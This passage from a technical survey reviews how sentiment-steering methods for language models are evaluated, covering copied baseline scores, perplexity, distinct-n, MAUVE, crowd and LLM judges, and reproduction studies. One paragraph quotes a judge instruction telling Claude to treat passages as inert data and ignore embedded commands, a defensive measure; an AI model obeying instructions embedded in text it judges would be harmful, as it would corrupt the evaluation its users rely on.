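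Han and colleagues also prompted T5, a Google model designed to follow written task descriptions, to complete each sentence with the desired sentiment. With a positive target, 68.12% of its completions were positive on neutral prompts and 15.41% on negative prompts, well below DExperts. They also tried LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. With a positive target, only 26.88% of its texts on neutral prompts were positive, fewer than with no steering. The positive expert, trained with ordinary fine-tuning, scored 79.83%, so a failed training run seems a more likely cause of LoRA's low score than a weakness in fine-tuning itself.

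### Fresh measurements and copied ones

Most comparisons in this literature compare new scores for the proposed method with older scores for other methods. Lu and colleagues ran Quark and PPO and state that every other row comes from the DExperts paper. Deng and Raffel measured RAD and took their other rows from Liu and colleagues and from Lu and colleagues. The *Click* paper reports new scores only for its own method and its variants. Han and colleagues ran LM-Steer, the word bonuses, LoRA and T5, and their rows for DExperts, GeDi, DAPT and PPLM match the 2021 values to the second decimal.

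The TOLE paper mixes the two. Its PPLM and GeDi scores are the 2021 ones, but its Quark scores differ from the originals by 0.5 to 2 points, which suggests a new run. Its two PPO scores for steering toward positive sentiment match those of Lu and colleagues, but the two for steering toward negative sentiment do not. The table above uses the original values for Quark and PPO.

Copying results from earlier papers can also spread errors. The DExperts paper gives a perplexity of 45.83 for the large pair with a positive target, but Lu and colleagues list 25.83 for the same texts, and Deng and Raffel repeat the lower figure. The small and medium pairs have perplexities of 42.08 and 43.19, so 45.83 is almost certainly right, and the two later papers made DExperts look much more fluent than it was.

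The 94.46% score reported for DExperts in at least five papers comes from one measurement in 2021. Copying it is reasonable when the prompts, base model and classifier stay the same, and it saves a good deal of computing time. But it also means that DExperts always appears at the one strength its inventors chose, while RAD appears at twelve. A reader who picks RAD's best row is comparing a method tuned on the test set with one run at a single setting. DExperts might also score better on the opposing prompts with a higher α or more candidate words.

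### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few scores from recent work could extend the table. The NeuroSteer comparison mixes base models of different sizes, and Lorandi and Belz list a steering strength of zero, which turns DExperts off, for their run on the neutral prompts.

Other papers use different prompts or classifiers. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) uses the short PPLM openings, steers only toward positive sentiment, and generates texts of 12, 20 and 50 tokens. It scores them with three sentiment classifiers, and its method had the highest average probability of positive sentiment on all three. The result is therefore less likely to depend on the quirks of a single classifier, although the openings are easy to steer. *Palette of Language Models* uses a classifier for Twitter posts to score its continuations of film reviews. With Llama 2 7B, its method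 improved on the best earlier one by 1.5 points when turning negative reviews positive and by 4.5 points in the other direction.

In addition to the average, *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* reports how positive the worst continuation of each prompt is and how often at least 90% of the continuations are positive. These measures would also be informative for the DExperts prompts, since the positive share is only an average.

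## Fluency, diversity and steering strength

A sentiment score means little without evidence that the text is still readable. A program that answered every prompt by writing "wonderful" twenty times would almost certainly have a positive share of 100%. Most papers on steering also report perplexity as a measure of fluency and distinct-n as a measure of diversity.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model that scores it. For a continuation of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

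PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Suppose the scoring model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. Their product is 0.00025, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.00025, or about 8. This is the perplexity the text would have if each token were one of eight equally likely options. If the last token had a probability of 0.0002 instead, the perplexity would be about 25. In a continuation of 20 tokens, the same hundredfold drop in one token's probability would raise the perplexity by only about 26%.

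Liu and colleagues measured the perplexity of every continuation with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and averaged the results. Lu and colleagues report using the same model, as do Deng and Raffel. GPT-2 XL was trained on the same web text as GPT-2 Large, the base model, so a low perplexity means that a continuation resembles what a GPT-2 model would write without steering.

### Distinct-n

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the number of words. "The food was good and the service was good" has nine words, six of them different, so its distinct-1 is 0.67. It has eight word pairs, but "was good" occurs twice, which leaves seven different pairs and a distinct-2 of 7/9, or 0.78.

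Liu and colleagues computed the measure over all 25 continuations of a prompt together, so it falls both when a continuation repeats itself and when the continuations resemble each other. The "wonderful" program would output the same word 500 times per prompt, so its distinct-1 would be 1/500, or 0.002.

DExperts barely changes the diversity of the text. Unsteered GPT-2 Large had a distinct-2 of 0.84, compared with 0.83 for the large DExperts pair when steering toward positive text and 0.84 when steering toward negative. GeDi fell to 0.80 for the positive target. A high distinct-n doesn't prove quality, because incoherent text also rarely repeats itself. PPLM scored 0.86, higher than the unsteered model, but had by far the worst perplexity.

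A sharp drop in diversity is more informative. In a toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues trained one version of Quark only on the highest-reward fifth of its texts. The toxicity score fell from 0.194 to 0.115, which would have made this the best version on toxicity alone. But distinct-2 fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9.

### What more strength costs

When Liu and colleagues varied α from −3.4 to 3.4 on 1,000 neutral prompts, sentiment and perplexity changed smoothly together. In the full test, perplexity was 29.28 without steering, 45.83 at α = 3.2 and 45.91 at α = −3.2. The gains from stronger steering were already shrinking at ±3.2, but scores on neutral prompts were close to 100% by then, which left few texts to convert. The best strength for opposing prompts could well be higher.

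RAD's results include the negative prompts at every steering strength. The table shows Deng and Raffel's results for steering toward positive sentiment with 20 and 50 candidate tokens (k). The positive shares are for negative prompts.

| β | Positive share, k = 20 | Perplexity, k = 20 | Distinct-2, k = 20 | Positive share, k = 50 | Perplexity, k = 50 | Distinct-2, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
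| 10 | 19.99 | 12.86 | 0.79 | 22.43 | 17.98 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 35.24 | 14.60 | 0.78 | 41.56 | 21.02 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 43.94 | 16.70 | 0.77 | 52.25 | 25.02 | 0.81 |
| 40 | 48.37 | 19.23 | 0.76 | 57.91 | 28.99 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 51.19 | 21.77 | 0.75 | 61.64 | 33.97 | 0.79 |
| 60 | 53.21 | 25.06 | 0.73 | 63.57 | 39.23 | 0.78 |

With 50 candidates, increasing β improved steering more and raised perplexity less when β was low. Going from β = 10 to 20 added 19 percentage points to steering success and raised perplexity by 3. Going from 50 to 60 added 2 points and raised perplexity by 5. On neutral prompts, the increase from 50 to 60 added only 0.3 points.

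Quark involves a similar trade-off during training. In Lu and colleagues' toxicity tests, a heavier penalty for departing from the original GPT-2 lowered perplexity but made the text slightly more toxic.

### Four methods on the same two openings

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, drew strength curves for PPLM, FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts, using each to steer GPT-2 Medium toward positive sentiment. At each strength, they generated 50 texts of 50 tokens from each of two openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful". They used a classifier trained on IMDb reviews to estimate the probability that a text was positive, and the original GPT model from 2018 to measure perplexity.

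They then fitted a straight line to the smooth part of each curve. The line's slope is the rise in perplexity as the probability of positive sentiment goes from 0 to 1. DExperts had a slope of 64.5, so a gain of 10 percentage points in positivity raised perplexity by about 6.5 points. For PPLM, the same gain raised it by about 13.7.

Gu and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to steering at the wrong moments. In one of their topic examples, PPLM pushed a text about the potato toward military subjects, and the text ended in repetitions of "war". Their remedy, CAT-PAW, adjusts the steering strength at every step. Its simpler version adds up the base model's probabilities for a list of sentiment words, divides the sum by a fixed threshold and multiplies the steering strength by the result. It therefore steers strongly after "The fruit tastes", where a word of praise or complaint is likely,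 and barely steers where such words are unlikely.

The next table gives the slopes with and without this version of CAT-PAW. The last column comes from an additional test on the 15 PPLM openings, which did not use CAT-PAW and used the same top-10 sampling for every method.

| Method | Sampling, two openings | Slope, two openings | Slope with CAT-PAW, two openings | Slope, 15 openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
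| PPLM | Top-10 | 136.7 | 56.8 | 127.1 |
| GeDi | Top-100 | 82.2 | 36.5 | 94.4 |
| FUDGE | Top-200 | 72.5 | 17.7 | 53.6 |
| DExperts | Top-100 | 64.5 | 29.8 | 68.4 |

CAT-PAW cut every slope by more than half. PPLM loses the most text quality for the control it gains in both tests, but whether FUDGE or DExperts loses more depends on the test. The methods also used different sampling settings in the first test.

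A straight line fits these curves only roughly. At the point that Gu and colleagues chose as FUDGE's best, the probability of positive sentiment was 25 percentage points above the unsteered model's. Perplexity was only 1.4 points higher, whereas a slope of 72.5 would imply a rise of 18. They chose this point partly for its distance below the fitted line, and because each point is based on 100 texts, that choice favors samples that scored well by chance.

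They tested DExperts only up to α = 1.6, half the strength used in the original paper, because they capped each method's strength below the point where its text degenerated. They generated longer texts and kept the 100 most probable tokens at each step, which may explain why DExperts broke down at a lower α than in the original paper.

### Why whole curves are fairer

If one method produces more positive text and another has lower perplexity, a single pair of results can't show which is better, because the first may have been run at a higher steering strength. Troshin and colleagues plot fluency against control for each method across a range of strengths, then compare the methods' fluency at the same level of control. A method whose curve is better everywhere is the better choice at any strength. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much control the user needs.

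The comparison between RAD's two settings, 20 and 50 candidates, changes when perplexity is held equal. At β = 60, using 50 candidates instead of 20 raises the score on negative prompts by 10 points, but it also raises perplexity from 25 to 39. At a perplexity of 25, the two settings are almost tied, at 53.21% with 20 candidates and 52.25% with 50. At a perplexity of about 21 or 22, 20 candidates do better, with 51% against roughly 43%. The advantage of 50 candidates is that raising β can take the score above 60%, if the user accepts the higher perplexity.

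With a negative target, steering was more effective with the larger number of candidates. At perplexities of about 26, 36.20% of continuations of positive prompts were still positive, compared with 44.76% with the smaller number.

Troshin and colleagues used the same kind of plot for sentiment and found that the low-rank model distilled from RAD had a slightly better curve than RAD itself, while the version trained directly on labels had a slightly worse one. Quark and PPO appear in such plots as single points because the published results cover only one setting of each.

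### How perplexity misleads

These comparisons assume that equal perplexity means equal fluency. It often doesn't.

**Narrower sampling lowers perplexity.** Gu and colleagues tested unsteered GPT-2 Medium on the same two openings and found a perplexity of 21.82 with top-10 sampling, 45.58 with top-100 and 58.04 with top-200. This is why PPLM had a perplexity of 36 at its best point and DExperts had 59, even though steering had raised both by about 14 and DExperts had made a larger gain in positive text. RAD's near tie at a perplexity of 25 has the same problem, because the version with 20 candidates reached that value with less varied text (a distinct-2 of 0.73 against 0.81).

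**A few bad texts can greatly raise the mean perplexity.** PPLM had a mean perplexity of 142.11 for the positive target and 181.78 for the negative. Liu and colleagues attribute this to occasional continuations with extremely high values. For example, if 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 11,200, the mean is about 142, while the median is 30. Averaging the logarithms and converting back would give about 32. PPLM's high mean is a sign that it sometimes fails badly, but almost no guide to its typical text. In the toxicity tests, where its settings had been tuned, PPLM's mean was only 32.58.

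**Dull and repetitive text scores well on perplexity.** Take the "wonderful" program, and suppose the scoring model gives the first "wonderful" a probability of 0.001, the second 0.05 and each of the other eighteen 0.9, because the pattern is obvious by then. The perplexity would be about 1.8, far below that of any method in these tests. Only distinct-n would reveal the repetition, which is why Gu and colleagues report it.

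**Successful steering can raise perplexity even when the text is well written.** The scoring model assigns low probability to a cheerful turn after a grim opening, and to a sudden change of subject. The positive expert alone had a perplexity of 64.32, which Liu and colleagues describe as poor fluency, but much of that figure could come from its tendency to turn to films. On negative prompts, their human raters found DExperts more fluent than unsteered GPT-2, even though DExperts had the higher perplexity.

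Perplexity also depends on the prompts and the scoring procedure. With top-10 sampling, unsteered GPT-2 Medium had a perplexity of 21.82 on the two negative openings and 41.65 on the 15 PPLM openings. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* explains that perplexity is usually lower when the scoring model has more of the preceding text. In an example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, perplexity was 19.44 when the model processed a corpus in separate blocks and 16.44 when the blocks overlapped.

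Lightning AI, a software company, warns in the documentation of its metrics library that perplexity is unsuitable for evaluating text generation. It was designed to test how well a model predicts existing text. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues, a standard version of GPT-2 predicted Wikipedia text better than one trained to avoid repetition, with perplexities of 24.23 and 27.97. But when the two models wrote text by always choosing the most probable token, 69% of the standard model's word pairs were repeats, compared with 19% for the other model. Papers on steering instead have a second model score the generated text, which makes perplexity usable as a warning sign but not as a measure of quality. SLOR, a variant that corrects for how rare the words are, sometimes ranks methods differently than perplexity does.

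### Unsteered GPT-2 at 29.28 and 11.42

In the RAD paper, Deng and Raffel list a perplexity of 11.42 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 29.28 in the DExperts paper. The lower number also appears in the earlier Quark paper, among the baselines that Lu and colleagues took from the DExperts paper. Most of the other baselines kept their original values.

| Model | Liu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Deng and Raffel |
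|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 29.28 | 11.42 | 11.42 |
| DExperts, target positive | 45.83 | 25.83 | 25.83 |
| DExperts, target negative | 45.91 | 45.91 | 45.91 |
| DAPT, target positive | 30.52 | 30.52 | 30.52 |
| GeDi, target positive | 58.41 | 58.41 | 58.41 |

The discrepancy changes how fluent the older methods appear. In the original results, DAPT is almost as fluent as the unsteered model, which makes sense for a model trained further on the same kind of web text. In the later tables, its perplexity is 2.7 times that of the unsteered model.

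The toxicity results show the same pattern. The DExperts paper reports a perplexity of 25.45 for unsteered GPT-2 Large and the Quark paper reports 11.31, while both give the same values for PPLM, GeDi, DAPT and DExperts. A misprint is therefore unlikely to explain the GPT-2 numbers. The DExperts value of 25.83 still looks like a copying error, but the distinct-2 and distinct-3 scores in that row also changed, from 0.83 to 0.84, so Lu and colleagues may have worked from another version of the results.

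The cause of the lower GPT-2 values is unclear. Narrower sampling could produce a gap of this size, but Lu and colleagues describe the same nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. They may have rescored the texts differently. The instructions for their released code mention a separate perplexity script but don't give its scoring settings or a reference value for GPT-2.

RAD's toxicity tests provide some evidence that Deng and Raffel calculated perplexity differently from Liu and colleagues. Deng and Raffel report perplexities of 10.42 to 12.93 for unsteered LLaMA models, while Liu and colleagues reported 25.45 for GPT-2 Large with the same prompts and nucleus setting. If both teams used the same calculation, the perplexity of LLaMA's text was only about 40 to 50% of GPT-2 Large's, even though the scoring model was GPT-2 XL. That is possible, since the LLaMA models write better, but a difference in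 calculation seems at least as likely.

The answer affects how RAD compares with DExperts. If all the perplexities are on one scale, RAD is clearly better, because even its strongest setting has a lower perplexity than DExperts and far more positive text after negative prompts. If RAD's perplexities instead belong with the unsteered value of 11.42, each method should be compared with its own unsteered value, and RAD's lead would depend on the number of candidates. DExperts raised perplexity to 1.57 times its unsteered value and had a positive share of 36.42% on negative prompts. RAD with 50 candidates reached the same multiple at its weakest setting, with a share of only 22.43%. With 20 candidates, it reached that multiple between β = 30 and 40, with a share of about 46%.

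Troshin and colleagues avoided the problem in a toxicity test. They generated new text from 1,000 prompts with DExperts and their distilled low-rank model, using 20 candidate tokens for both and varying the steering strength of each. The low-rank model had the better curve. For sentiment, they took the older methods' results from Deng and Raffel, so the same uncertainty applies to that comparison.

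### MAUVE

MAUVE compares two whole collections of texts instead of scoring each text separately. A language model turns every text into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorts the lists into groups of similar texts. This gives two sets of proportions, P and Q, which show how each collection is spread over the groups. The program then mixes the two in every ratio, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and for each mixture plots the point

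(exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of proportions is from another, and c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 for identical proportions and approaches 0 as the collections become more different.

MAUVE is usually used to compare generated text with human writing, as Lu and colleagues did in their repetition experiment. The standard model scored 0.03 and the model trained to avoid repetition scored 0.82. These scores revealed a failure that perplexity on Wikipedia text did not show.

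Troshin and colleagues instead used the unsteered model's own text as the reference, with c = 5 and 1,000 prompts. Their MAUVE scores therefore measure how much steering changed the text, not how human it sounds. Suppose all texts fall into two groups, cheerful and gloomy, and steering changes their proportions from 50% each to 90% and 10%. For an equal mixture of the steered and unsteered distributions, the point on the MAUVE curve is then about (0.56, 0.65) instead of (1, 1), even if every steered text is flawless. A method could get a perfect score only by leaving the proportions unchanged. This is less of a problem when comparing two methods at the same positive share, because both have to change the sentiment by the same amount. A lower score then suggests that the method also changed other things.

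## Judgments by people and by language models

A sentiment label doesn't show whether a continuation makes sense after its prompt, and perplexity is only a rough guide, so DExperts, Quark and Click also had crowd workers compare texts in pairs. Han and colleagues did the same for LM-Steer, but their raters compared toxicity, so the results provide no evidence about sentiment.

### The DExperts study

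Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi on 30 neutral, 30 negative and 30 positive prompts, all drawn at random. They steered the neutral prompts in both directions, so the 90 prompts made 120 tasks. Each task had two pairs of texts for each of the five comparisons, which gave 1,200 pairs. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated every pair. They chose the text that better achieved the desired sentiment, the more fluent text and the more topical text, meaning the one that was natural, relevant and followed logically from the prompt. They could also rate the two texts as equal on any question.

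When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, raters preferred DExperts on sentiment in 62 to 78% of the comparisons with GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment, but its text was much less fluent and less topical. When the task was to turn negative prompts positive, DExperts did better than the other five methods on all three questions. Liu and colleagues found similar trends on the neutral prompts.

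The result for GeDi shows that human raters can catch faults that a sentiment classifier can miss. In one published example, GeDi continues "Trust in automation can only evolve from" with "bad code to worse developers that don't know what they're doing". The continuation is plainly negative, so a sentiment classifier should count it as a success, but a reader notices that trust can't evolve from bad code to worse developers.

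The study was small, with only 60 pairs of texts from 30 prompts for each comparison in each setting. For a preference of 70%, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points if the three ratings of a pair were independent, and about 12 if the three raters always agreed. Liu and colleagues report neither the agreement between raters nor a significance test. A preference of 78% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the sample is too small to show whether DExperts or GeDi was better at turning positive prompts negative.

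### The Quark and Click studies

Lu and colleagues compared their system with six others, using 100 negative and 100 positive prompts but no neutral ones. They again used two pairs of texts per prompt for each comparison, or 2,400 pairs in total, and three workers who had passed a qualification test rated each pair. The *Click* study also used 100 prompts of each kind and three raters per comparison. It compared Click with four other systems and took their texts from the DExperts release.

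The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which raters found the new method's text closer to the target sentiment, followed by the percentage in which they preferred the competing method's. The rest were ties.

| Comparison | Negative prompts, target positive | Positive prompts, target negative |
|---|---|---|
| Quark against GPT-2 | 58 to 4 | 47 to 14 |
| Quark against DAPT | 48 to 12 | 51 to 12 |
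| Quark against CTRL | 46 to 12 | 48 to 18 |
| Quark against GeDi | 38 to 14 | 39 to 31 |
| Quark against DExperts | 32 to 18 | 37 to 29 |
| Quark against PPO | 16 to 6 | 37 to 21 |
| Click against DAPT | 59 to 12 | 60 to 14 |
| Click against CTRL | 53 to 8 | 54 to 9 |
| Click against DExperts | 46 to 20 | 54 to 14 |
| Click against GeDi | 45 to 17 | 53 to 17 |

The new method did better in all 20 comparisons, as it did in the classifier scores. Both Quark and Click trained on the judge classifier's output, so these comparisons are the best evidence that they changed the sentiment of the text rather than just exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

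The sizes of the differences match less well. If raters had followed the classifier's labels and declared a tie whenever both texts had the same label, the gap between wins and losses would equal the gap between the two methods' classifier scores. For Quark and DExperts, the gaps were close, at 14 and 8 points for the raters and 10 and 8 for the classifier. On negative prompts, Click led DExperts by 26 points with the raters, about half its 49-point lead with the classifier. On positive prompts, the raters' gap between these two methods was 40 points, well above the classifier's 27. There is no reason to expect an exact match, because raters can prefer the stronger of two texts with the same label and can disagree with the label itself.

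Neither study compared Click with Quark. Click beat DExperts by more than Quark did in both directions, which fits its higher classifier scores. However, the two studies used different raters and samples of prompts, and one group of raters may have declared ties more readily than the other.

### Fluency and topicality

Lu and colleagues conclude that raters consistently found Quark more topical and more fluent than all previous methods, but their results include three exact ties. Quark tied with GeDi on fluency after negative prompts, at 26% each, and with DAPT on both fluency and topicality after positive prompts. Quark's advantage over DExperts in fluency was small after negative prompts (27 to 23) and larger after positive prompts (40 to 23).

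Click was about as fluent and topical as the methods it was compared with. When the target sentiment was positive, raters preferred Click's fluency in 26% of comparisons with DExperts and preferred that of DExperts in 27%, although Click's perplexity was higher (57 compared with 46). Apparently, either the difference in perplexity was too small for readers to notice, or it came from cheerful turns that the scoring model gave a low probability but that did not surprise the raters.

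In the Quark study, Lu and colleagues told raters that a topical text also "maintains consistent tone" with the prompt. A method succeeds on an opposing prompt by changing the tone, so a rater who followed this instruction closely would have rated a successful text as less topical. Yet on negative prompts Quark beat unsteered GPT-2 by 32 to 7 on topicality and 36 to 10 on fluency. On positive prompts, where Quark had to turn the text negative, it led by only 21 to 18 on topicality and 28 to 24 on fluency.

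Raters may like pleasant text and give it better marks on every question. Liu and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that readers may not expect a negative turn after a positive opening. Under either explanation, ratings of fluency and topicality depend partly on sentiment, so they do not measure writing quality alone.

### Agreement between raters

Of the three studies, only *Click* reports how well raters agreed on sentiment. It uses Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

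κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is how often two raters of the same item agreed, and Pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For sentiment, it was 0.36 with a positive target and 0.33 with a negative one. For fluency, it was 0.35 with both targets. For topicality, it was 0.44 with a positive target and 0.39 with a negative one. The paper describes values in this range as fair or moderate.

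With a positive target, raters on average chose Click in 51% of comparisons, the opponent in 14%, and a tie in 35%. Two people answering at random in these proportions would agree about 40% of the time (0.51² + 0.14² + 0.35²), so a kappa of 0.36 corresponds to agreement in roughly 62% of cases. Individual verdicts are therefore unreliable, and only averages over many pairs mean much.

*Click* also applies a sign test, which ignores the ties and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. All eight differences in sentiment are significant at the 5% level, and none of the differences in fluency or topicality are.

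Lu and colleagues report rater agreement only for a separate study of repetitive text, in which raters scored single texts on a five-point scale. They report no significance tests for sentiment. Quark's narrowest leads, 37 to 29 over DExperts and 39 to 31 over GeDi on positive prompts, may be due to chance. For the lead over DExperts, a sign test gives a p-value of about 0.2 if each of the 200 pairs counts once, and about 0.02 if all 600 ratings count as independent. The right value lies between these, because three ratings of the same pair are neither identical nor independent.

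### The limits of paired comparison

Comparing two texts is easier than grading one, and it removes differences in strictness between raters. A harsh rater and a lenient one can agree on which of two reviews is more positive even if only the lenient one would call it positive. But preferences are relative, so they don't measure how often texts have the target sentiment. If one text calls a film boring and the other calls it a disgrace, the first is more positive, but both are failures when the target is positive. For PPLM, Dathathri and colleagues also showed people pairs of texts, but let them answer that both or neither had the target sentiment, which gives a percentage of texts with that sentiment.

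The results also apply only to the kinds of prompts that the researchers sampled. Even 100 prompts are a small part of a set of 2,500, though a random sample should represent that set fairly well. No sample from the three sets can represent the many mildly positive or negative sentences on the web, because Liu and colleagues left those out. Each team compared only its own method with the others, so the studies don't rank the older methods against each other.

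### GPT-4.1 as a judge with a neutral label

Two studies from November 2026 steer a model by changing its internal activations and use a language model to judge sentiment. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labels continuations in 11 languages as positive, negative or neutral. GPT-4.1 is instructed to judge the dominant sentiment of the main narrative and ignore stray phrases such as "Answer:". A text is positive if it evaluates something favorably, either openly ("I am happy") or by implication ("the process is efficient"), and negative if it evaluates something unfavorably in either way. Neutral covers purely factual or descriptive text, as well as questions and instructions without emotional content.

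With "neutral" as a third label, a factual continuation counts as a failure whether the target is positive or negative, whereas the DExperts test counts it as a success for one of the two. But this means the scores can't be compared with older ones. For example, if 60% of an unsteered model's texts are neutral and the rest are evenly split between positive and negative, its control accuracy is 20%, not 50%.

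The researchers checked the judge, GPT-4.1, against one person in English and one in Javanese. For each language, they took 50 texts that GPT-4.1 had labeled positive, 50 negative and 50 neutral, shuffled them and hid the labels. One of the paper's authors then labeled the English texts using the same definitions and agreed with GPT-4.1 on 145 of 150 (96.7%). A volunteer native speaker did the same for the Javanese texts and agreed on 117 of 150 (78.0%).

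| Label from GPT-4.1 (50 texts each) | Human label, English | Human label, Javanese |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50 positive | 36 positive, 7 neutral, 7 negative |
| Negative | 47 negative, 3 neutral | 46 negative, 3 neutral, 1 positive |
| Neutral | 48 neutral, 1 positive, 1 negative | 35 neutral, 6 positive, 9 negative |

The paper stresses that most of the Javanese errors were confusions with neutral, and that GPT-4.1 labelled a negative text positive in only 7 of 150 cases. However, those 7 were among the 50 texts it labelled positive, so the rate relevant to trusting a positive label is 14%.

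The errors could noticeably change a score. Suppose GPT-4.1 labels 60% of a method's Javanese texts positive, 30% neutral and 10% negative. At the error rates in the table, the native speaker would call only about 47% of them positive (0.6 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.02). If GPT-4.1 gave English texts the same mix of labels, the figure would be about 61%, so its score would be almost exactly right.

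Because the check used one person per language, it can't show whether a disagreement comes from the judge's mistake or from an ambiguous text, which two Javanese speakers might also disagree about. The paper reports no such check for the other nine languages and warns that language models are less reliable judges in languages with few resources. It also did not examine fluency or relevance in depth, so a text could get the right label and still be incoherent.

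### Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge with a graded scale

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, studied whether language models act on internal states associated with good and bad feelings. They steered models while the models described visits to imaginary "zones". To check whether this changed the tone of the descriptions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, rate each passage on two scales. Valence, the emotional tone of the experience described, ran from −3 for very negative or distressing, through 0 for neutral or flat, to +3 for very positive. Coherence ran from 1 for gibberish or repeated fragments to 5 for fluent and sensible text. The instructions told the judge to treat the passage as inert data and not to obey any instructions in it, since generated text can contain sentences that look like commands.

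A graded scale can record differences in strength that two labels miss. In one session with negative steering, the model first described a zone as "surreal yet intriguing" and wrote that it was fascinated by the place. Later it described the same zone as "downright terrifying". A two-way classifier might well label both passages negative. A program that only repeats "wonderful" could get +3 for valence but should get 1 on the separate coherence rating.

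The graded scale has its own drawbacks. An average of 0 can come from uniformly flat text or from an even mix of ecstatic and miserable passages, so it can't replace the percentage of texts on target. Averaging also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Emotional tone is also not quite the same as evaluation. "The process is efficient" is positive under the instructions for GPT-4.1, but a judge of emotional tone could reasonably give it a 0.

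Berg and Kaiser report no comparison of Claude's ratings with human ones. The judge and the method also overlap, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the happy and unhappy passages from which they calculated the steering direction. If Claude's standard for positive text is unusual, the steered text could match that standard and get high ratings for it. This matters little for their main results, which rest on the choices the steered models made between zones, but it would matter much more in a comparison of steering methods ranked by the judge's ratings.

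## Re-running published systems under common conditions

Most of the scores so far come from each method's inventors. Other researchers can check these scores by repeating the original experiment as exactly as possible or by testing several systems under the same new conditions. Michela Lorandi and Anya Belz of Dublin City University have done both.

### An exact repetition

In *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) re-ran MultiCTG and PriorCTG, two systems by Gu and colleagues. Both steer GPT-2 Medium with a prefix made of numbers. An encoder turns training texts into points in a high-dimensional space, where positive texts fill one region and sports stories another. To write a positive sports story, MultiCTG searches for a point where the two regions meet and gives it to GPT-2 as the prefix. The regions have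 irregular shapes, so PriorCTG first converts them into simple bell-shaped distributions, which are easier to combine. An option called "extend" also moves the point away from the opposite sentiment.

Lorandi and Belz downloaded the code and the trained models and generated new texts from the 35 PPLM prefixes, five per prefix for each target sentiment. They scored sentiment with the original classifier, a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa trained on Yelp reviews. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of texts classified as having the target sentiment.

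| System | Property | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriorCTG | Sentiment | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| PriorCTG with "extend" | Sentiment | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| PriorCTG | Not toxic | 90.7 | 96.9 |
| PriorCTG with "extend" | Not toxic | 95.7 | 99.9 |
| MultiCTG, three properties at once | Sentiment | 86.7 | 84.9 |
| MultiCTG, three properties at once | Topic | 84.8 | 84.5 |
| MultiCTG, three properties at once | Not toxic | 90.7 | 95.9 |

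Lorandi and Belz expressed the shifts on one scale with a coefficient of variation corrected for small samples. For two scores, it nearly equals the difference between them as a percentage of their mean. It averaged 1.2 when the systems controlled one property and 1.4 when they controlled several. Lorandi and Belz report that it rarely falls below 5 when human evaluations are repeated.

Lorandi and Belz counted each comparison of two system variants on one measure as a separate finding, and all 31 findings came out the same way as before. But they only compared variants developed by the same researchers and did not re-run any rival methods, so the repetition can't show whether PriorCTG outperforms those methods.

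Toxicity scores changed the most. The paper names Perspective, a Google service that rates comments, as the toxicity scorer, but the released script uses a DeBERTa classifier trained on a public set of toxic comments. Lorandi and Belz tried both and kept the script's classifier because its scores were closer to the published ones.

With a positive target, PriorCTG's sentiment score was 99.9% both originally and in the re-run. This can't be the percentage of 175 texts classified as positive, since a single miss would lower it to 99.4%. Perhaps the script averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting labels, or there were more texts than the description implies.

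### Twelve systems and one procedure

Repeating an experiment exactly means using its original sentiment classifier, and the classifiers differ from paper to paper. Lorandi and Belz (2023), in *How to Control Sentiment in Text Generation*, surveyed 19 papers and found six methods tested on the PPLM prefixes, each with a different classifier. Some of the six papers reported the average probability of positive sentiment instead of the percentage of positive texts. Only the diversity scores were directly comparable.

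Results on the DExperts prompts were easier to compare, because three methods in the survey had used the same classifier on them. With a positive target, DisCup reached 94.98% on the neutral prompts and 64.96% on the negative ones. BeamR, which generates several candidate texts by beam search and reweights them with a sentiment model, reached 98.87% and 74.37%. However, each method's inventors reported these figures themselves, and the TOLE paper lists 49.92% for DisCup on the negative prompts, 15 points lower.

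For their comparative study, Lorandi and Belz therefore generated all the texts themselves and scored them the same way. They started with 380 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology research. Of these, 44 presented a system for controlling sentiment, topic or required keywords, and only 10 of those came with both code and trained models. They dropped two of the 10 because their topic labels didn't match the others'. They then added CTRL and PPLM, which aren't in the archive, and two general-purpose chat models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Meta's Llama 2 70B Chat.

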